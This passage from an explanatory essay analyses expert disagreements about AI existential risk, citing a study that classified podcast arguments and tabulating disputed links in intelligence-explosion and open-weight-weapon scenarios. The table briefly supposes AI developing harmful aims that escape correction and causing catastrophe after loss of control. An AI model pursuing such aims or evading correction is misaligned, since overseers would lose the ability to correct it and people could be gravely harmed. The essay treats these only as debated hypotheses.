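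Old remedies would help in both stories, but a familiar harm can still have an unfamiliar cause or happen much faster. LeCun also appealed to history, saying that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replied that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. Past recoveries are good evidence only if people can also recover from the next failure.

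### The main disputed links

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure what such disagreements are about. They used language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises, then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Of the disagreements that didn't depend on another disagreement, roughly 40 percent were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. Almost all of the remaining 4 percent or so must be about definitions (author's arithmetic).

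These figures describe one podcast, whose guests aren't a representative sample of experts. Speakers also left many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts debated for months also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The experts barely converged, which suggests that disputes about facts can be hard to settle.

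Values probably matter more in deciding what to do, because policymakers have to weigh a possible catastrophe against the benefits people would give up. The table gives the author's own classification, in which "facts" includes causes and forecasts as well as the present state of the world.

| Story | Disputed link | What people disagree about | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | From AI assistance to automated research | Whether AI can choose good research questions as well as carry out the work | Facts; also definitions, because "leading" research can mean several things |
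| Intelligence explosion | From more AI researchers to faster progress | How much extra researchers can achieve without extra chips | Facts |
| Intelligence explosion | From faster progress to an explosion | Whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner | Facts |
| Intelligence explosion | From an explosion to loss of control | Whether harmful aims would arise, last and escape correction | Facts; also definitions of "misalignment" and "loss of control" |
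| Intelligence explosion | From loss of control to catastrophe | What a superintelligent AI could do in the physical world, and how | Facts, though nobody can safely test them in full |
| Intelligence explosion | From the risk to a slowdown | How much progress to give up for more safety | Values, once people agree on the likely effects |
| Open-weight weapons | From closed models to open ones | How long open-weight models take to catch up in dangerous skills | Facts; also definitions, because the answer depends on the tests |
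| Open-weight weapons | From model knowledge to a working weapon | How much AI helps people who lack laboratory experience | Facts |
| Open-weight weapons | From ability to an attack | How many people want to kill on a large scale and would persist | Facts |
| Open-weight weapons | From publication to added risk | Whether to compare a new model with textbooks, closed models or existing open ones | Definitions first, then facts |
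| Open-weight weapons | From added risk to a ban on release | How to weigh safety against privacy, competition and independence from large companies | Values, once people agree on the likely effects |
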